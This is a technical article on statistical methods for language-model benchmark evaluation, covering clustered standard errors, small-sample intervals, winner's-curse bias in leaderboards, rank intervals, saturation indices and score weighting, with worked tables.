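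With item-level results, an evaluator can calculate the larger error without estimating $\rho$. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ from source $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average, Miller's clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each source and then squares the sum, so a source on which the model does unusually well or badly throughout adds a lot to the error bar. For a paired comparison, the differences between the models' scores replace the scores. Miller's measurements on Anthropic models show how much the correction varies.

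| Benchmark | Items | Sources | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 text passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 text passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 mathematics problems in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's items are worth only about 1,000 independent ones, while the correction for RACE-H is minor.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each grade-school mathematics problem made from a shared template, to measure how shared templates affect the spread of scores. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems for a small Qwen model. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about the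 same width, and the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same repository was about 0.04, but the 500 tasks come from just 12 repositories. If each repository had the same number of tasks, the design effect would be 2.5 and the error bar for performance on new repositories would be 1.6 times as wide. The figures on Wang's website do not include this correction.

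Clustered standard errors are unreliable when the tasks come from few sources. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole sources, and with ten templates its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Coverage fell to 53% with 40 tasks from two repositories, and to zero with one repository, because a single repository gives no information about differences between repositories. Qiu instead estimated $\rho$ from separate data and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for pass@1, but only to 76% for pass@16 with ten templates, so the correction is unreliable in that case.

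The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a source. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters, in a model that reproduces Miller's paired and clustered formulas for two systems. Clustering by subject makes sense if the aim is to generalise to new subjects, but less so if any replacement benchmark would cover the same 14.

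Qiu demonstrates the difference on MATH-500, grouping the problems by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of groups changed from one sample to the next, compared with 99% when the mix stayed fixed.

Miller's invented comparison of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, shows how clustering can affect a conclusion. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, so Dreadnought wins on two of the three benchmarks. However, when the analysis pairs the models' scores on each question and clusters the MGSM items, only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant.

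### Intervals for small benchmarks

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores follow a bell-shaped normal curve. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using this interval for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Near 0% or 100%, the curve of possible scores is lopsided, but the interval is still symmetrical and can extend beyond 100%. If a model passes every item, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval implies complete certainty.

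To measure the problem, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items and a known true pass rate. With 100 items, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. The bootstrap also fell short. They recommend two alternatives that are easy to calculate:

- The Wilson interval contains every true rate $\theta$ for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at $\theta$ instead of at the observed score.
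- A Bayesian interval starts by treating all true rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $S$ passes in $N$ items, the plausible rates follow a $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+N-S)$ distribution, and the interval contains its middle 95%.

A third option, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The table applies the methods to a 30-problem test such as the AIME.

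| Method | 29 of 30 right | 30 of 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 90.2% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.3% to 99.4% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform starting point | 83.3% to 99.2% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 82.8% to 99.9% | 88.4% to 100% |

The choice of interval method can matter a great deal, but it matters little for a HumanEval score near 80%. With 131 passes out of 164, the normal interval is 73.7% to 86.0% and the Wilson interval is 73.1% to 85.3%.

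Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is adequate when its assumptions hold, but say that the alternatives are just as easy to use and do no worse on large benchmarks. Their main simulations favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When they repeated the tests with mostly strong or mostly weak models, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered the true rate at least as often as the normal ones. The Wilson interval doesn't assume any distribution for the true rates.

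Paired and clustered comparisons on small benchmarks are harder. In the simulations, only Bayesian methods came close to 95% coverage on small paired sets, and on small clustered sets only a Bayesian model that included the clusters came close. These methods take more work than a one-line formula. For two models with one attempt per item, the exact sign test is a simpler option that doesn't rely on the normal approximation.

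Some researchers accept very small benchmarks because the tasks are too hard to pass by guessing. Wang agrees that a single solution to an important open problem would be convincing. But such a success is very unlikely, so most tests of this kind produce no information. Once models pass some of the tasks, two models can differ by chance by a few passes, as they can on easier tasks.

### When only the pass rate is public

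Many leaderboards publish one pass rate per model and no item-level results. If each model made one attempt per item, Wang's rule still gives an approximate threshold for distinguishing a difference from noise. On MATH-500, a model scoring 96.4% needs a lead of about 1.6 points, so Gemini 3 Pro's 0.4-point lead over GPT-5 on Vals AI's list could easily be noise.

With several attempts per item, a reader can calculate limits for the error. Heiner and colleagues do this for sudo L7, on which each model makes three attempts at each of 60 tasks. If $r$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task, the standard error of a pass rate is

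$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{60} \times \frac{1+2r}{3}}.$$

If all tasks are equally hard for the model, $r$ is 0 and the 180 attempts count as 180 independent results. If the three attempts at each task always agree, $r$ is 1 and the 180 attempts count as only 60. These are the two extremes, so at a pass rate of 50% the 95% margin must lie between ±7.3 and ±12.7 points. For any benchmark with $n$ items, $K$ attempts per item and a pass rate of $p$, the standard error likewise lies between $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(nK)}$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

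For a difference between two models, the variances add. The table applies this to three pairs from the sudo L7 leaderboard of November 2026.

| Models | Gap (points) | Threshold if $r = 0$ | Threshold if $r = 1$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (52.2%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (46.1%) | 6.1 | 10.3 | 17.9 | Within the noise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (46.1%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33.9%) | 12.2 | 10.0 | 17.4 | Undecided |
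| Claude Fable 5.2 (52.2%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (32.2%) | 20.0 | 10.0 | 17.3 | Clear difference |

Of the 171 pairs among the 19 models, 78 differ by more than the higher threshold. The thresholds assume unpaired results, but the models all attempted the same tasks, so item-level results might show that some of the smaller gaps are significant too. The calculation also treats the 60 tasks as independent, although they come from only 25 repositories. If tasks from the same repository tend to pass or fail together, even the higher threshold could be too low for a claim about work in other repositories.

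## Ranking many models

The error bars so far apply to models that an evaluator chose before seeing the results. Leaderboard readers usually look at the sorted scores first and then focus on the top model. Selecting a model this way makes the top score too high on average, even when every score on the list is an unbiased estimate.

### Why the top score is too high

Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of passing a one-item benchmark. Each model's score is either 0% or 100% and averages 50%. But the higher of the two scores is 100% unless both models fail, which happens a quarter of the time, so the winning score averages 75%.

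The effect is smaller on a benchmark of realistic size, but it grows with the number of models. Suppose each model has a true pass rate of 80% and takes a test of 500 items, so the standard error of each score is 1.8 points. The normal approximation gives these averages.

| Equally good models | Average top score | Average bottom score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 77.2% |
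| 100 | 84.5% | 75.5% |

With 100 models, first and last place are 9 points apart even though all the models are equally good. These figures assume that the models' results are independent, but models tend to fail the same hard items, so luck creates smaller gaps between their scores. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the top score among ten models would be about 1.9 points too high instead of 2.8.

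In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated it for two models with true pass rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 items. The winning score averaged 51.5%, but the winner's true rate averaged 50.3%, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true rates were 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always won and the bias was under 0.01 points. The bias is therefore largest when models are closely matched, as they usually are at the top of a leaderboard.

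### Estimating the bias by resampling

Xu and colleagues use a version of the bootstrap to estimate the bias from item-level results. The figures in these steps are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks.

1. The evaluator arranges the results in a table with one row per item and one column per model.
2. A program draws $m$ of the $N$ rows at random, with replacement. Xu and colleagues set $m = N^{0.9}$, rounded down, which is 268 for 500 tasks. Drawing whole rows means that all models still face the same items.
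3. The program ranks the models on the drawn items. For each position, it takes the score that the model there achieved on the draw and subtracts that model's score on the full benchmark. If the first-placed model scores 81.0% on the draw and 79.2% on the full benchmark, the excess is 1.8 points.
4. After 5,000 draws, the program averages the excess for each position. Scores on fewer items vary more, so it multiplies the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, here 0.73. If $\hat\tau_{(k)}$ is the full score of the model that takes position $k$ in a draw, and $\hat\tau^{*}_{(k)}$ its score on that draw, the adjustment is

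$$\hat b(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\text{mean}\big(\hat\tau^{*}_{(k)} - \hat\tau_{(k)}\big).$$

5. The evaluator subtracts $\hat b(k)$ from the published score at position $k$. The adjustment belongs to the position, whichever model holds it.
6. The same draws give rank probabilities, which are the shares of draws in which a model takes each position.
7. A model's rank interval leaves out the best and worst 10% of its positions, so it covers at least 80% of the draws.
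8. Going down the leaderboard, a model joins the current tier if its rank interval shares at least one position with all the others in the tier. Intervals of 1–6, 2–13 and 5–21 have positions 5 and 6 in common, so those models form one tier. A model with an interval of 7–25 would start the next.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 rows with replacement. Some gaps between models in the full table are due to luck, but the bootstrap treats them as real. A model that was lucky on the full benchmark therefore keeps ranking first in the draws, which makes the estimated bias too small. A smaller draw has more random variation, which outweighs more of these accidental gaps.

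Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true rate. The winner's score was too high by an average of 1.41 points before correction, 0.46 after the ordinary bootstrap and 0.21 after the smaller draws. The root-mean-square error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, so the corrected score still needs an error bar.

It can also subtract too much when one model is clearly ahead. In the two-model simulation with a 10-point gap, it subtracted an average of 0.18 points, although the bias was almost zero.

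### Results on 14 benchmarks

The adjustments at first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. Two or more models shared the leading tier on 12 of the 14. The table shows eight of the benchmarks. Tau2-Bench simulates customer service, LiveBench combines several kinds of question, and AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench use a language model to judge the replies.

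| Benchmark | Items | Models | Top score | Adjustment (points) | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.87 | 4 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.53 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |
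| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 1.11 | 2 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |

The two largest adjustments are for benchmarks with only 50 items. When models score close together, adding items shrinks the bias at the same rate as the standard error. Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing the bias to half a point on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,500 tasks.

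Each entry on SWE-bench Verified combines a language model with agent software. In the February 2026 snapshot, two entries tied for first with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only when the lead exceeds the estimated bias. Because that estimate is an average, a slightly larger lead could still be luck, so the paired standard error of the difference is a stricter test.

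The figure of 13 models depends on the width of the rank intervals. The leading tier grows to 15 models with 90% intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. It shrank to 4 when Xu and colleagues made results for all tasks from the same repository vary together. However, that check did not use the smaller draws, which make ranks more variable, and 12 repositories are too few for a reliable answer. The first-place adjustment barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.16 points. (The 0.90 in the table is the average for the two tied positions.) The bias estimate is therefore more reliable than the membership of the tier.

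To test the method on real results, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark into random halves 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustment on one half, then checked the same models' scores on the other. The average error at first place fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points, and the errors at places two to five fell by about half. On SWE-bench Verified, the first-place error fell from 1.96 to 0.18. The method did less well on LiveBench's instruction-following items, where 3.2 of 7.8 points of error remained. On two benchmarks with clear leaders, Tau2-Bench telecom and the combined LiveBench, the adjustment was larger than the bias and made the error slightly worse.

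Resampling covers only the models in the table. A developer who privately tests ten versions and submits the best one has already ranked those versions, and nobody outside can correct for that selection without the other nine scores.

### Rank intervals from paired tests

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds rank intervals from significance tests instead. On one dataset, it runs a paired test for every pair of models. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If 3 of 20 models are significantly better than model A and 12 are significantly worse, A's interval runs from 4 to 8.

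With many models to compare, some differences will appear significant by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore use Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence when more comparisons remain unresolved. When 20 remain, the next difference must be significant at the 0.025/20 level, which takes a lead of about 3 standard errors. The paired standard error measured for SWE-bench Verified is 1.9 points, so the lead there must be almost 6 points.

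In return, the intervals come with a guarantee. In simulations with tied models, they contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for ordinary bootstrap intervals. If three models tie for first, each has true ranks 1 to 3, and its interval must include all three. Neuhof and Benjamini did not test the smaller draws of Xu and colleagues, which are meant to handle ties. Xu and colleagues offer their intervals as a summary of the draws and do not guarantee joint coverage.

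A second step predicts a model's rank on a new dataset of the same kind. With 19 datasets, for example, the evaluator could form an interval from the second-smallest of the 19 best plausible ranks to the second-largest of the 19 worst. If each original interval has 95% coverage, the new interval contains the model's rank on a new dataset at least 75% of the time. The guarantee applies to a model chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover one that a reader picked because it came first.

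Paired tests suit a claim such as "this model is among the best five" when a false claim would do serious harm. Resampling suits a published leaderboard because it gives more detail, including the correction to the top score.

### Dropping items from a benchmark

Another common check is to remove some items and see whether the ranking changes. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* for KINA, a benchmark of 899 ten-option questions from 261 disciplines. The 42 models they ranked scored between 14.5% and 53.2%. They drew 1,000 random subsets of each size, keeping the mix of disciplines, and compared the order of the top ten models on each subset with the full ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The third and last columns below are calculated, and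 the last assumes that no item appears twice in a subset.

| Items kept | Rank correlation | Pairs reversed, of 45 | Leader stays first | Chance movement of a score, relative to a new set of 899 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 2.5 | 94% | 71% |
| 70% | 0.93 | 1.6 | 98% | 46% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.7 | 100% | 24% |

Jin and colleagues, who call the run preliminary, conclude that the top-ten ranking is highly stable, but they warn that gaps below about 2 points are too small to resolve. Seven of the nine gaps between neighbours in their top ten are smaller than that. The leader usually keeps its place, as expected with a lead of 3.3 points.

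The last column shows why such checks look reassuring. A subset with 90% of the items shares all of them with the full benchmark, so the two scores can hardly differ. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the item scores and $f$ the share of items kept, the difference between a model's subset score and its full score has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(\frac{1}{f}-1\right).$$

For two separate sets of $N$ items, the variance is $2\sigma^2/N$. At $f = 0.9$, scores move a quarter as much as between two separate sets, and at $f = 1$ they would not move at all, however small the benchmark. Half-sized subsets are the most informative of the three, because their scores move about as much as the full score typically differs from the true rate. They still don't show how scores would change on new items by other authors, which might differ in kind.

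### How often near-ties reverse

Rank correlation can also be high when two rankings disagree on the order of many neighbouring models. Suppose 100 models swap places in pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on. Only 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs are reversed, so the correlation is still 0.98. The same swaps among ten models give 0.78. Adding weak models to a leaderboard raises the correlation because nearly all the new pairs are easy to order.

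Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured reversals among close pairs directly. They looked for items that models from one family, such as Qwen or Llama, pass more often than equally able models from other families. Within each subject and difficulty level, they kept the half of the items with the smallest such differences and weighted them to preserve the original mix. To avoid circular results, they chose the items using models from one group of uploaders and ranked models from another. The table shows how often two models from different families changed order when their scores on the full benchmark were within 1 point of each other.

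| Benchmark | Rank correlation, all models | Near-ties reversed, least-favouring half | Near-ties reversed, random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.92 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.92 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.95 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.90 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Half of these pairs would reverse if the full ranking did not help predict their order, and the share on MMLU-Pro is close to half. But only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversed, because most models are far apart.

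The random halves give a better estimate of ordinary chance, and they reversed between 11% and 35% of near-ties. The extra reversals on four of the benchmarks are harder to interpret. An item that favours a family may test something its models really are better at, and Zheng and Yang do not argue that removing such items gives a better test. The extra reversals also fell from 17–29 points to 8–23 when they adjusted for ability with a different statistical model. Either way, a lead of less than 1 point often depends on which items the benchmark includes.

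### Very small subsets

Some evaluators use far fewer items to save money. In 2022, a single run of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, could cost more than $10,000. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 well-chosen MMLU items could predict a then-recent model's full score to within about 2 points on average. For a model with a pass rate of 70%, an estimate from 100 random items would be off by about 3.7 points on average.

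Their method uses the results of models that have already taken the full test to group items that the same models tend to pass. It then picks one item from the centre of each group and weights it by the size of the group. The best version groups items with an item response model, which describes each item by its difficulty and the abilities it needs, and uses the same model to estimate results on the missing items. Because the items are chosen using older models' results, the estimated score can be misleading for a model with unusual strengths, such as one specialised in medicine.

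An average error of 2 points is small enough for following a model's progress during training, but too large for ranking close competitors. If the errors for two models are independent and normally distributed, a model that is truly 1 point better would appear worse about 39% of the time.

### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level anyone can expect on it. If the scores are indistinguishable but not yet close to that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, since better models may still pull ahead.

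Their saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$:

$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high. Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9.

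Those counts depend heavily on $n_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of items. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the comparison, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the actual number, so 500 items count as 22 and MMLU's 14,042 as 118. The next table shows the index calculated with the square root and with the actual number for two real leaderboards and two invented ones.

| Leaderboard | Items | First and fifth score | Index with $\sqrt{n}$ | Index with $n$ |
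|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 500 | 79.2%, 76.8% | 0.96 (very high) | 0.43 (moderate) |
| KINA | 899 | 53.2%, 43.9% | 0.60 (moderate) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Invented, near the ceiling | 500 | 96%, 92% | 0.73 (high) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Invented, mid-range | 500 | 52%, 48% | 0.93 (very high) | 0.20 (low) |

Using the square root of the number of items as the sample size means that two models on SWE-bench Verified must be about 24 points apart to differ significantly, which is far too strict. Some reduction is reasonable when items come from shared sources, but accounting for clustering left DROP's 9,622 items equivalent to about 1,000, while the square root would leave 98. In the paper's own check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label with the full number of items. Their order from least to most saturated changed much less, with a correlation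 of 0.92. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing benchmarks, but the finding that "nearly half are saturated" results mostly from the formula.

The formula also has no term for closeness to the ceiling, so a high index can mean either saturation or stagnation. In the last two rows of the table, the best model still fails almost half the items on the mid-range benchmark, yet that benchmark gets a higher index than the one near the ceiling.

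Akhtar and colleagues also compared saturation across kinds of benchmark. Benchmarks with larger test sets had lower index values, partly because a larger $n$ lowers the index for any given gap. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test-set size had the most consistent associations with saturation when all the properties were analyzed together. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, while multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks hardly differed.

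Private test sets made no measurable difference either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, which is too few to rule out a large effect. Even a benchmark without leaks will saturate once models become good enough to solve it.

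## Pooling over topics, benchmarks and models

Many published scores are averages over subjects, benchmarks or even models. Every average weights its parts, and different weights can change which model ranks first.

### Weighting by item or by subject

MMLU's 57 subjects range in size from 100 questions, in abstract algebra for example, to 1,534 in professional law. If $p_t$ is a model's pass rate in subject $t$ and the weights $w_t$ add up to 1, its pooled pass rate is

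$$S = \sum_t w_t\,p_t.$$

Professional law has a weight of 10.9%, its share of the questions, when scores are averaged over questions, and 1/57, or 1.8%, when they are averaged over subjects. A model that improves by 20 points in that subject and nowhere else gains 2.2 points on the question average and 0.4 on the subject average.

Neither set of weights closely reflects what people ask a model. The size of a subject probably reflects how much practice material the students who built MMLU could find online. Equal weights depend on how MMLU divides up the fields, and mathematics counts several times because it has separate elementary, high school and college subjects. They also make a question in a 100-question subject count 15 times as much as a law question, which gives lucky guesses in small subjects more influence. An evaluator who knows what the model is for can choose weights to match.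 Otherwise, the scores for each subject are more useful than either average.

### Better on every kind of item, lower overall

The weights distort a comparison more when they differ between the models. Suppose two models each attempt a different set of 200 programming problems.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 108 of 120 (90%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Hard problems | 32 of 80 (40%) | 69 of 150 (46%) |
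| All problems | 140 of 200 (70%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |

Model B has a higher pass rate than Model A on both easy and hard problems, but its overall score is 12 points lower because 75% of its problems were hard, compared with 40% of Model A's. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

The repair is to choose one mix and apply it to both models.

| Mix | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% easy, 40% hard | 70.0% | 74.8% |
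| 50% easy, 50% hard | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| 25% easy, 75% hard | 52.5% | 58.0% |

Model B leads with any mix of problems because it is ahead on both kinds. If each model were ahead on one kind, the winner would depend on the mix, and the evaluator would have to justify the mix.

Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. With equal weights, B leads by 5 points and the unpaired standard error is 4.0, so the 95% interval is −2.9 to +12.9. These results don't establish that B is better, but they give no reason to prefer A.

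This can happen with LiveCodeBench when evaluators score each model only on problems published after its training cutoff. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) count 322 easy, 383 medium and 350 hard problems in version 6. Subtracting the 511 problems in version 2 shows how the mix of difficulty levels changed.

| | Problems up to May 2024 | Later problems, up to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
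| Easy | 182 (36%) | 140 (26%) |
| Medium | 206 (40%) | 177 (33%) |
| Hard | 123 (24%) | 227 (42%) |
| Score of a model that passes 83% of easy, 45% of medium and 18% of hard problems | 52.0% | 43.5% |

The rates in the last row are the pooled pass rates of the 66 models in Meng and colleagues' data. A model with these rates would score 8.5 points lower on the later problems, only because more of them are hard. This could easily reverse the ranking of two models with different cutoffs.

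An evaluator can calculate the easy, medium and hard pass rates separately and weight them by a fixed mix, such as 322 to 383 to 350. This doesn't correct for problems becoming harder within a difficulty level. A safer option is to score both models only on problems newer than the later of the two cutoffs. That leaves fewer problems, but they are the same for both models, so a paired comparison is possible.

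### How much the mix matters in practice

Benchmarks with similar names can cover very different mixes of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which a small language model labelled each question by subject and skill. More than half of the questions in the English MMLU are in the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of those in its Korean counterpart, KMMLU, are in science, technology and mathematics. A model that scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU may be weaker in Korean or weaker in science.

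The same paper compared 15 models whose weights anyone can download. About 31 of the 105 possible pairs of models ranked in a different order on science questions than on questions about art and sports. Among pairs with similar accuracy in English, the median gap in overall accuracy was 1.2 points, but the typical gap within a subject was 4.7 points. The average model's score varied by 3.4 points across sets of 1,000 English questions drawn in four different mixes.

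They also built question sets for particular uses, such as a legal chatbot. Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first on a general set, but Qwen3-30B replaced it on the legal set, where Qwen3-32B fell from third place to below fifth. The change in first place could be due to chance. The subject labels agreed with reference labels 87% of the time, and random labelling errors would tend to make the subjects look more alike than they are.

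Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose an index called Harmony for how well one average represents a whole benchmark. Their method first groups items on which a model makes similar predictions. If group $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the items, and the model's accuracy is $a_i$ on that group and $\mu$ overall, then

$$q_i = \frac{w_i\,e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-((a_j-\mu)/b)^2}}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \log q_i,$$

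where $k$ is the number of groups and $b$ sets how quickly a group loses weight as its accuracy moves away from the average. The index is 1 when all groups have the same size and accuracy.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated the index for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found large differences between the benchmarks. They then removed very similar items, taking out more where the index was low. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which covers medical research.

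The index is hard to interpret. A benchmark with 90% of its questions in one group and 10% in another gets only 0.47, even if the model is equally accurate on both groups and the average therefore describes each perfectly. The formula also ties $b$ to the typical spread of the group accuracies, so three equal groups with accuracies of 45%, 50% and 55% get the same index, 0.98, as three with accuracies of 30%, 50% and 70%. A table of scores by subject would show the difference.

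### Averaging scores, averaging ranks and fitting an ability

An evaluator can combine several benchmarks by averaging a model's scores, which treats a point on one benchmark as worth the same as a point on any other. If the models score between 88% and 92% on one benchmark and between 20% and 70% on another, the second will largely determine their ranking. Random guessing also raises some scores more than others, so *SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) first corrects the scores for guessing, as in the GPT-3 example for MMLU.

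Averaging ranks avoids the problem of unequal scales but ignores the size of each lead. It also makes the result depend on which other models are in the table, as in this invented example.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average score | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 50% | 73.3% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 89% | 79% | 70% | 79.3% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
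| C | 70% | 60% | 62% | 64.0% | | 2.67 |
| D | 65% | 55% | 60% | 60.0% | | 3.67 |

Model A beats B by one point on two of the three benchmarks, so it has the better average rank when only those two models are ranked. Adding two weaker models reverses the order, though A's and B's scores stay the same. The same weakness affects the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over benchmarks.

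The choice between averaging scores and averaging ranks matters less when the differences between models are large. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) did both in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*. EngGPT2 placed ahead of four other Italian models and behind GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B under both methods.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, replaces the average with an estimate of ability. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, model $m$ has an ability $\theta_m$, item $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$, and the chance of a right answer is

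$$p_{mi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}.$$

A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. Raising the ability by 1 increases that chance to 73%. On an item the model already passes 95% of the time, the same increase in ability adds only 3 percentage points. The two-parameter version multiplies $\theta_m-b_i$ by a slope $\alpha_i$, which is large for items that sharply separate weak and strong models.

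Because the fit accounts for difficulty, models can take different items and still get comparable ability estimates. In the example with easy and hard problems, it would rate B above A. But there must be enough overlap to link the items, and an item's difficulty must be the same for every model. The method also assumes that one number describes each model and that results aren't missing because they were bad. A developer who published only a new model's best benchmark results would raise its estimated ability.

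### Two composite indices

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each.

| Evaluation | Category | Weight | Items | Effect of one item (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 15% | 91 | Depends on comparisons with other models |
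| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | 657 | 0.01 |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Science | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| AA-Omniscience | General | 15% | 3,000 | under 0.01 |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

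The last column is calculated from the weights and item counts. One physics problem in CritPt counts as much as 25 questions in HLE-Diamond. Small evaluations with large weights also add noise. If the items are random samples, the eight evaluations other than AA-Briefcase could by themselves give the index a standard error of up to about 1.5 points.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from wins and losses as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts this rating for its index by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1, so a gain of 100 Elo adds 0.75 points to the index. It freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so models added later don't change the scores of earlier ones.

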